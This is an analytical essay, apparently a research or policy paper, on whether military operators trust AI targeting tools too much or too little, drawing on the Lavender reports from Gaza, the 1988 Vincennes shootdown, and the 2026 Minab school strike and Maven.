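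Outsiders have few ways to check +972's accounts. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 had shared them with The Guardian, so The Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the IDF's systems, although it finds that the tools served speed more than accuracy.

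The Post's investigation, which drew on more than a dozen people, supports some of +972's claims and qualifies others. In the NZ Herald's text of the investigation, sources said that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or from Gospel, a system that proposes buildings, took between three minutes and five hours. Even three minutes is nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. Both accounts could be true. B. was describing a single step, after which someone still had to assess the expected harm to civilians, and practice may have differed between units.

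The Post also described a rule that +972's account largely leaves out. Analysts had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the requirement fell to one at the outset of the war. One soldier said badly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male. The IDF replied that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and that the tools had made targeting more accurate.

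Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tries to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that the IDF describes how its staff are supposed to use the tools, while the officers describe how they did use them. He notes that the IDF never explicitly denied the 20-second review. His reading seems the most plausible one for the early weeks, at least for some units, but his supporting evidence is weaker. He calculates that Israel struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, and guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty to review them. On those figures, each lawyer would have had nearly 17 minutes per target, far more than 20 seconds. By +972's account, the army also did not approve Lavender for general use until after those 100 hours. In a reply below the essay, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that not every target file needs a lawyer's review,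 and that Elliott had relied too readily on unnamed sources.

### Deference and obedience

The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described some deference to the machine, in which an officer trusts a score and looks no further. But they mostly described obeying superiors, and said they had to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order. An officer who has orders to check only whether the target is male may obey while privately thinking the check worthless.

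That policy set a very high threshold for rejecting a name. If one name in ten is wrong and nobody tries to find out which, approving ten names means attacking nine militants and one other person. A commander who accepts this acts as if killing the wrong person were less than nine times as bad as leaving a militant alive, before counting the families in the same houses. One officer defended the policy in similar terms, saying that a junior militant was not worth the time and that the army was willing to live with the margin of error. Teaching operators to recognise Lavender's mistakes would have done little good while they were under orders not to look for them.

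Several experts who commented on the reports also distinguished the technology from the decisions about how to use it. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 Magazine that the technology was a problem, but that people decided how the military used it. The journalist Brian Merchant argued that AI gives armed forces a rationale for violence they already wanted to commit. On this view, Lavender shows that commanders were permissive, and is only weak evidence of automation bias among their subordinates.

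Still, there are signs of real deference. B. said that his unit did more checks at first and dropped them once the system seemed to be right most of the time, which is how complacency usually develops. He also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Commanders may also have over-trusted the system when they applied one sample's result to tens of thousands of people.

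The Post's reporting suggests how an investigator could distinguish deference from obedience to orders. An analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it. If analysts were free to look and seldom did, that would point to deference. Analysts who looked, had doubts and approved the target anyway were probably following orders. The reports senior commanders received did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, so the commanders could hardly weigh a machine's advice properly.

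### The duty to take precautions

Under the law of war, the main question is whether the attackers did enough to verify the target. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is not civilian. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty as customary law, which binds every state. The IDF says it follows the rules on precautions.

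A crew under rocket fire can feasibly check less than planners who intend to bomb a house when a suspect comes home at night. By his own figures, B. seems to have had time to do more, since 60 checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, although other duties may have filled his day. The officer who defended the policy said that in war there is no time to investigate every target. Critics can answer that the army created much of this shortage of time when it extended its list from a few dozen senior figures to tens of thousands of junior ones.

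A system's good average accuracy does not satisfy the duty to verify a target if a further check on that particular person was feasible. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that their use risked violating the rule of distinction. The duty to verify applies to everyone who plans or decides on an attack, including the commander who sets how much checking is enough.

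### When a missed error is a crime

A state can violate the law of war without any individual having committed a war crime. Coco analyses autonomous weapons, but in one of his two scenarios an operator authorises each attack, so most of his analysis also applies to decision-support systems.

The Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. To convict an operator of intentionally attacking civilians, prosecutors would have to prove that the operator knew the target was civilian and meant to attack it. An operator who believed a machine's mistaken report that the target was military would lack both the knowledge and the intent, which lawyers call a mistake of fact. Coco explains that an honest mistake excuses the operator even if it is unreasonable, though a judge may take a wildly unreasonable belief as a sign that the operator is lying. Automation bias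 can therefore work as a defence, because the more completely an operator trusted the system, the harder it is to prove knowledge.

Other bodies of law set a lower standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, which means foreseeing that a result may happen and going ahead anyway. Some national laws could punish negligence, where the operator should have seen the risk but did not. Coco also raises the possibility of strict liability, which would require no guilty state of mind. The table applies each standard to two operators who approve an attack on a civilian, honestly believing that the target is probably a fighter.

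| Standard | Operator who never doubted the system | Operator who saw a real risk of error and went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | Not responsible | Probably not responsible |
| Recklessness | Not responsible | May be responsible |
| Negligence | Responsible if a reasonable person would have checked | Responsible if the risk was unjustifiable |
| Strict liability | Responsible | Responsible |

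The officers in the Lavender reports said they knew that about one name in ten was wrong, which would put them in the right-hand column. Knowing that there is a 10% chance of error falls far short of knowing that a particular man is a civilian, but it might be enough for recklessness. If the errors were independent, an officer who approved 50 such names would have had a 99.5% chance of including at least one wrong person. Coco does not consider whether a court could treat that near-certainty as knowledge, and prosecutors would still have to prove that the officer intended to attack civilians.

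Commanders are also hard to hold responsible for what their operators did. Under the usual reading of command responsibility, a superior answers for subordinates' crimes, and there may be no crime if the operators lacked the required state of mind. Prosecutors would then have to base their case on what the commander personally knew and intended when deciding how thoroughly operators had to check.

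Coco suggests lawmakers consider a negligence or strict-liability offence, perhaps with lighter sentences, to encourage operators to take more care. He cites early studies in which people showed less automation bias when they had to account for their decisions, but acknowledges researchers dispute the finding. Such an offence would make most sense for operators who have the time, information and authority to check. If a commander has ordered a 20-second review, the offence could punish a junior analyst for a standard somebody else chose.

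### The lack of measurements on soldiers

In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on AI in military targeting. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. Their testimony shows that this view is now widespread, but it is expert opinion and does not measure how often operators approve bad targets.

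The same objection applies to much of the academic literature, which often assumes that soldiers have the bias without measuring it. The psychological studies that Coco relies on come mainly from civilian settings such as aviation. In one line of experiments, people with an automated aid did better than people without one when the aid worked, but worse when it was wrong, even though they could have overruled it. Pilots also over-trusted systems such as engine-fire detectors even after learning that these could fail. Coco's main military example is the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, an accident with many other causes. His claims that rank and combat stress make deference worse are plausible, but he gives no measurements to support them.

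Soldiers sometimes overrule machines. Coco describes Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Elliott reports that Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, says Israeli lawyers and commanders have at times rejected targets that the software proposed. Neither example shows how often this happens, and people are more likely to remember a dramatic refusal than a routine approval. To measure deference, researchers would need to give soldiers some advice that is known to be wrong, and compare their decisions with those of soldiers who do the same task without that advice.

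## The case that operators trust the machine too little

The case of the Israeli officers who approved Lavender's names in seconds has become a standard argument for making operators more sceptical of machines. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, writes that legal and ethical scholars so often repeat the assumption that operators defer too much to machines that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, although nobody yet knows whether it holds in practice. He says these scholars overlook the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which operators trust the machine too little.

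Shereshevsky's argument starts from research suggesting that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high. Few decisions carry higher risks than whether to kill someone, so operators reviewing targets may be more inclined to reject good advice than to approve bad advice. He, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested this in an experiment and found no automation bias, though he calls it a single study with clear limitations.

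If he is right, some popular remedies would make matters worse. An operator who already doubts the machine too much gains nothing from a course on its failures, and a rule that operators must justify every approval would give them another reason to withhold it. International texts also tend to warn against too much trust. The passages on automation bias that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote from the Political Declaration and the UN talks do not mention aversion.

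### What is known about algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments come from forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the model forecast, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

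Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and an analyst working alone is wrong in 15%. Over 20 cases, the system will make one mistake on average and the analyst three. An analyst who stops using the system after its first mistake can therefore expect to make three times as many errors from then on as the system would have made.

It is less clear how far this applies to targeting. Participants in a forecasting study risk a little money and choose between a model and a person, whereas an operator usually receives the machine's advice and then decides. The effect of high stakes may also depend on who bears them. A mistake by Lavender could kill a family but put the officer who approved the name in little danger. In the Lavender reports, B.'s unit relaxed its checks despite the system's known errors, the opposite of what one would expect from the forecasting experiments.

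### The shooting down of Iran Air 655

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that aversion can do as much harm as automation bias, citing the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988. They say the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. They take this claim from the CSET brief by Kahn and colleagues, so the two accounts are not independent. Readers can check the claim against the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, which drew on the ship's data tapes.

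In the summer of 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, US warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the USS Stark the year before, and commanders had since told captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July weekend. Iran had just moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport.

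On 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, with about 290 people on board. Its route led towards the ship. Aegis detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft coming from Iran.

The airliner's transponder answered the ship's radio challenge in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But the ship's identification supervisor also saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screens. Soon after, an officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement.

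The crew sent repeated warnings on the military and international distress frequencies, but nobody answered. The airline's pilots were probably not listening to the international frequency, because they were busy with the climb and with air traffic control. Rogers had said he would fire at 20 miles, then held off because his sensors had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. In the final minute he heard that it was descending and gaining speed. He turned the firing key when it was about 12 miles away, and two missiles destroyed it, killing everyone on board. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide after learning of a possible threat.

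| | What the ship's computers recorded | What the crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III only, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, as well |
| Altitude at firing | Over 12,000 feet and climbing | Descending, with several recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 to 450 knots |
| Type of aircraft | None, until the crew entered "F-14" | F-14 fighter |

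The tapes therefore support only part of the claim. Aegis showed that the aircraft was climbing, as Kahn and colleagues say, but did not identify it as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The climb and the Mode III code were consistent with an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed civilian air routes. The crew had entered the only two identities on the screens, and both indicated an enemy.

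### Where the interface contributed

The false Mode II reading probably came from a control that was easy to misuse. The supervisor's panel showed replies from one area at a time. When he selected the airliner over Bandar Abbas, the panel began showing replies from there, but the area did not move with the aircraft, and he did not move it by hand for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Investigators concluded that he could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the airfield and attributed its code to the airliner.

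The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show an aircraft's current altitude. It appeared only as a number on the small readout at each console, after the operator had selected the aircraft. Rogers had his own display set to the gunboats and relied on what his air-defence adviser told him. The adviser had a readout directly in front of him, and according to General George Crist of US Central Command, a quick look would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

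Rogers's screen also showed the 20-mile-wide air route as a single line. He was suspicious because the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre, but it was well inside the route.

Track numbers may have added to the confusion. Aegis first assigned the airliner the number 4474, then switched to 4131, another ship's number for it. A British ship soon used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and one of the Vincennes's operators briefly called up that track. The investigation ruled out a mix-up in the data link between the ships. The other aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed that some of the crew remembered for the airliner. The similarity may be a coincidence, but an operator who looked up the old number would have read out the wrong aircraft's data.

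Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending and separate vital information from the rest. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The title of Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* suggests that early coverage had drawn a simpler lesson.

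### Whether the crew trusted Aegis too little

The investigation gives some support to the view that operators trusted the machine too little. It found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on data from his ship's computers. His air-defence adviser, explaining why he had not checked the altitude, said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with those people and thought them reliable. His explanation comes close to saying that he preferred human judgement to a machine's.

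But the crew did not generally distrust the system. Their radio warnings to the airliner gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, all close to what Aegis showed. The false reports of a descent came only in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The petty officer who made them may have misread his screen, or he may have called out the shrinking distance to the aircraft while others took the numbers for altitude. The whole error also began with too much faith in an electronic signal, the brief Mode II reply, which the system's main record did not contain.

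Navy medical specialists offered another explanation, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Once the crew expected an attack by an F-14, they unconsciously fitted new information to that expectation. This would explain why they disregarded both the numbers on their consoles and an officer's suggestion that the aircraft might be an airliner. Aversion to machines cannot explain why they disregarded the officer.

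Sailors on another American ship, the USS Sides, reached a better answer from similar data. Some thought the aircraft was a regular Iranian passenger flight, and their captain judged that it was no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not fighting gunboats.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. The crew's mistake had earlier passed up the chain of command to Crowe himself, who first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

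So the Vincennes is a strong example of people failing to use accurate data, but it is weak evidence of algorithm aversion. Even with this correction, the case still supports Kahn and colleagues' lesson that people trained to be sceptical of a system can misread it or trust it too little under extreme stress.

### What sufficient trust means

An operator trusts a system enough if its output can still change the operator's mind. The operator has to look at the output, weigh it by how reliable that kind of output is, and check further when it contradicts what everyone believes. On the Vincennes, operators had good reason to trust the altitude reading, because radar and transponder agreed on it, but much less reason to trust a single transponder code. Trusting the whole system to the same degree would have been wrong for one or the other.

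Operators who trust a machine too little ignore its good warnings along with its bad advice. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian, and software warns that 100 of the 1,000 may be civilian. It is right about 40 of them and wrong about 60. This means 40% of the targets with a warning are civilian, compared with about 1% of those without one. But an operator who notices that most warnings are wrong may conclude that the software is useless.

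If the operator removes every target that has a warning, 10 civilian targets remain on the list and 60 valid ones are lost. An operator who is tired of false alarms and dismisses three in four warnings without looking leaves 40 civilian targets on the list and loses only 15 valid ones. An operator with enough trust would re-examine the file after each warning. That requires 100 further checks instead of 1,000, and an operator who can tell civilian targets from valid ones could remove most of the civilian targets and keep most of the valid ones.

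### Who is harmed when an operator rejects advice

A recommendation to strike and a warning not to strike are both machine advice, but rejecting them has very different consequences.

| Machine's advice | If the advice is right and the operator rejects it | If the advice is wrong and the operator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Strike this target | An enemy survives and may attack later | Civilians are spared |
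| Do not strike, this is civilian | Civilians are killed | The force attacks a valid target |

The law also treats these errors differently. As Shereshevsky points out, the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so an operator who rejects a correct strike recommendation does not violate it. Ignoring a credible warning, however, may breach the duty to verify a target. A commander can also often reconsider a spared target, unless it is about to move or fire.

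If operators are reluctant to approve strikes on a machine's recommendation, the harm falls mainly on their own side's operations, and civilians near the target may benefit. This weakens the claim that aversion is as harmful as automation bias. So does Shereshevsky's own second concern, that software could raise the supply of lawful targets from perhaps 100 a year to 50 a day and so remove a practical limit on destruction. Operators who hesitate would restore some of that limit.

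Rejecting a correct warning of an incoming missile could kill a ship's whole crew. Captain Will Rogers of the USS Vincennes had the 1987 missile attack on the USS Stark in mind when he fired on what turned out to be an Iranian airliner in 1988. On land, a force that doesn't strike a correctly identified rocket launcher may leave civilians in its own cities exposed to attack.

The greatest danger to civilians comes from operators distrusting a machine's warnings against a strike, but there is little evidence on how often this happens. The experiment by Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross concerned approval of strikes, so it cannot show whether people also ignore a machine that advises against one. Research cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggests people might be more careful about ignoring such advice, because they blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction, and someone who overrides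 a warning has to act. Fear of an attack can reverse that, as it did on the Vincennes, where doing nothing seemed the greater risk.

The asymmetry gives Shereshevsky's side a good argument about training. A course that teaches operators to distrust the machine in general could make them more careful with strike recommendations but quicker to dismiss warnings. Armed forces could instead require independent evidence before anyone accepts a strike recommendation and a further check before anyone overrides a warning. An enemy might learn to trigger false warnings to protect its forces, so the rule on overrides would also need a way to clear warnings.

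## The case that the worst errors are out of the operator's sight

A rule about overriding warnings helps only when a warning appears. Before US forces struck a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, reviewers seem to have worked from a record that described the site as a military facility and gave them no reason to doubt it. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blame the people who gather intelligence and build target lists, often long before a war. On this view, neither training nor well-judged trust can help an operator notice what the screen does not show, so armed forces should focus on the data, vetting and organisation behind it.

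### How an error can pass every reviewer

An operator has no more reason to doubt an outdated record than a correct one if the two look alike, so the operator's sensitivity to such errors is zero. If 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are based on outdated records like this, an operator would have to reject about half the list to stop five of those 10.

Adding reviewers does not help catch errors that leave no sign in the record they all rely on. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. In 40 cases the file contains some sign of the error, and in the other 10 it is complete, consistent and out of date. Five people review each file, and each independently catches half of the errors that leave a sign. About one of those 40 errors gets past all five reviewers, and so do all 10 of the errors in outdated files. Training that raised each reviewer's catch rate from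 50% to 80% would stop roughly one more error, while updating half of the outdated files would stop five.

The errors that operators cannot see may also be the worst. An operator has reason to question a blurred image of a truck, but little reason to question a building that the database has listed as a headquarters for ten years. Planners can assign a large weapon to that building in advance, and each approval can make the next reviewer more confident without adding any information.

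The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently. If four of them follow the first, 20 of the 40 visible errors get through. The same training would then stop 12 of those, more than updating half the records would. Without figures on how many real targets are based on outdated records, the argument relies on cases, mainly Minab.

### What is known about the strike

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on the first day of the war, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

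Counts of the dead differ. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a figure from Iranian officials of at least 175, most of them children. In early April, the general prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a teacher (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The early figures above 170 are probably too high, since the prosecutor had no obvious reason to understate the toll. News reports usually describe a girls' school, but the prosecutor's list includes 73 boys and 47 girls.

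The Pentagon began a full investigation of the Iran school strike in March 2026 and had not published its report by mid-October. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. CNN found that the Pentagon had also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

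Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress had been asking for the findings since at least July. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. This would have little effect while the Pentagon describes the investigation as unfinished. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the report's release.

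Most of the detail that follows comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026, which drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials. Many outlets have repeated its findings, but that is not independent confirmation. The officials spoke anonymously, and some may have wanted to shift blame to another office or to the software.

### The signs that never reached the target database

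The school had once been part of a base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security reports that when the fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down and the building gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Bloomberg reports that the dividing walls and entrances were in place by about 2017, and that commercial satellite images from the following year show a football pitch and children's play markings.

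In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't connected to the database the US military uses to develop targets, so the database continued to list the site as a military facility. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Some headlines state that the analyst identified a school, but the fuller accounts mention only changes to the site. Those changes would have called for another look but might not have shown what the building was.

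The problems in the records went well beyond one entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes a central database called MIDB that dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs MIDB, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

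Evidence that the building was a school did exist, and much of it was public.

| Sign of a school | Where it was | What would have brought it to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entrances, pitch and play markings | Commercial satellite images from 2017 and 2018 | Comparing old images with current ones |
| The analyst's observations | An intelligence tool with no link to the target database | A link between the two, or a manual correction |
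| The school's name and activities | Business listings and the school's own online presence | An internet search |

The age of the satellite imagery complicates the claim that reviewers could not have seen the error. The New York Times found that targeting staff had relied on imagery about seven years old, which according to The Free Press Journal did not show the school. An image of that age would date from about 2019, after the pitch and the play markings had appeared in commercial pictures. The military's image may have been somewhat older or less sharp. Or the markings may have been visible, but people looking at a known military site saw nothing unusual. Albergotti's sources call the changes subtle, while Just Security calls them strong visual markers of a school. If the markings were visible, training in image analysis might have helped. The Pentagon could settle whether they were by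 publishing the image.

### Why the reviews did not find them

Minab was what the US military calls a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance. Albergotti's sources think the compound had probably been on a list that the United States has built up over decades and that military lawyers examine. They say the military would have taken the compound off the list had anyone identified a school there. Reviewers normally recheck such targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare satellite images for changes. Nobody has established whether anyone asked for this at Minab.

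Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all took part in the process, according to The New Indian Express. Officials familiar with the inquiry said confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. When The New York Times described the preliminary findings in March, officials still could not explain why nobody had double-checked the data.

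Vetting could have given the intelligence behind the target a new review, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Commanders request vetting mainly for targets that already look doubtful, so they may be least likely to request it where it is most needed, for targets based on outdated records that everyone trusts.

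The campaign's speed also left less time to check targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said staff had only days to assess and approve them after diplomatic talks collapsed.

The Pentagon had cut staff from its civilian-harm teams, which map where civilians live and work, assess who is likely to be present and propose less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. Someone looking for schools in Minab may check sources that a reviewer of military targets has no reason to open. Bloomberg reported that Central Command's team had shrunk from 10 people to one, and that no one on the team reviewed the site. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, later introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that tied the strike to his weakening of civilian protection.

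The cut removed a chance to catch the error, though even a team of 10 might not have checked this building among more than 1,000 targets. The team would have had a better chance if it had mapped schools and hospitals near Iranian bases before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress earlier in 2026 that the command was working to protect civilians better. The command held a symposium on the subject in October.

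A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to consider the strike an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The White House rejected this and said Iran was the only party in the conflict to have committed war crimes.

### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite imagery, radar and informants' reports. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging within a single program. Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them, choose munitions and work out the fuel required. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for it. CSIS estimates that the 1,000 targets of the first day were ten times what US forces could have managed before Maven.

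Accounts of the language model's role vary widely. Air Force Times describes Claude as ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. Defense One argues that the emphasis on the chatbot is misplaced, because Claude is one component of a larger system. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. The Decoder writes that Claude, within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these accounts shows that Claude selected the school, though a reader could easily infer it because US forces also hit about that many targets.

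Nobody has shown publicly whether Maven proposed the school, moved it up the list or merely displayed an entry that planners had already chosen. Albergotti's sources say that the military's AI currently helps mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The Minab compound was neither, which makes it more likely that the school entered the process from the old list. There is also no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas treats it as unresolved whether AI tools contributed to battlefield errors in the war.

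### What staff expected Maven to catch

Bloomberg reported, citing officials familiar with the inquiry, that some Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the failure. People who know its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users can come to expect more of a system than its contract promises.

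If both accounts are right, nobody took responsibility for an important check. Some staff thought the software was looking for old records, while the company considered this the government's job. Inside the government, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the data and Central Command used it without making sure it was current.

A mistaken belief of this kind changes what an operator infers when the system raises no alert. Suppose 1% of the records are outdated and staff think Maven flags nine in ten of those. They would put the chance that an unflagged record is outdated at about 0.1%. If Maven actually flags none, the chance is still 1%. On a list of 1,000 targets, they would expect about one outdated record when there were really 10, and would have much less reason to open a current satellite image. These figures are invented, but they show how a system can lead to omission errors even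 when it does everything its makers promised.

### Whether the error was upstream or a failure of system knowledge

Those who place the error upstream can point out that a correct entry in the target database would have saved the school, whatever anyone believed about Maven. Correcting the staff's belief would have been less certain to save it. An officer who knew that the software did not check for old records would have had reason to worry about every target on the list, but would still have needed an image, a note or a search result to tell the school apart from the real military sites around it.

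Training in what a system does not check could still have helped. The missing evidence was not on the screen, but reviewers could have found some of it with a recent image or an internet search. One sentence telling staff that Maven did not verify the age of its records would have given them a reason to look. This lesson is simpler than most of what the Patriot crews needed to learn, because it requires no skill in reading ambiguous tracks. An interface that displayed the age of each record could have served as a reminder.

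Bloomberg's finding is limited evidence for this second reading. It refers to some personnel at Central Command, and nobody has shown that they included the people who handled the Minab file, or that staff who understood Maven better would have had the time or authority to look further.

The upstream explanation fits the Minab strike better, because the error could not have happened without the false record but might have happened without the belief about Maven. Still, the false record does not excuse the people who used it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that the system grew out of, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Under the law of war, planners are also expected to take feasible steps to verify a target, and searching public websites for a school seems feasible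 when the target is chosen in advance.

Both readings rely partly on hindsight. After a disaster, investigators can search the files for one building and find the note everyone missed, but beforehand the same tools may have held hundreds of notes about new walls and gates at sites that were still military. Linking the databases would have delivered all of them, and someone would have had to work out which ones mattered.

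### Changes to Maven and to the data

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions look for anything that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said the functions had already found some anomalies.

This is a sensible change, and it fits Albergotti's argument that software could have prevented the disaster, since computers are good at comparing images and searching public records. Some targeting experts have similarly proposed checking targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. But a count of anomalies is little evidence of how well the functions work. To show that, Palantir or the Pentagon would have to test the software on records known to be outdated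 and report how many it flagged, along with how often it flagged correct records. The functions could find a note like the one from 2019 only if somebody had connected them to the tool that holds it. A public map may also omit a new school or contain false entries planted by an enemy.

The update also changes what operators need to know. Staff who expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence were wrong before the update but may now be partly right, which makes their belief harder to correct. A reviewer who hears that the software looks for outdated records may stop checking for them, even if it catches only half.

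Software also cannot fix the shortage of people who know how to develop a target. Shanahan said targeting had nearly died out as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Rebuilding the field would take years of recruitment and training, mostly for the analysts who maintain target records before a war rather than the officers who approve targets once it starts.

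### The false report about a Chinese ship

An incident during the same war shows how an error can become hidden within a few steps. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air, though nobody had recommended a strike.

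The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* explains that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable.

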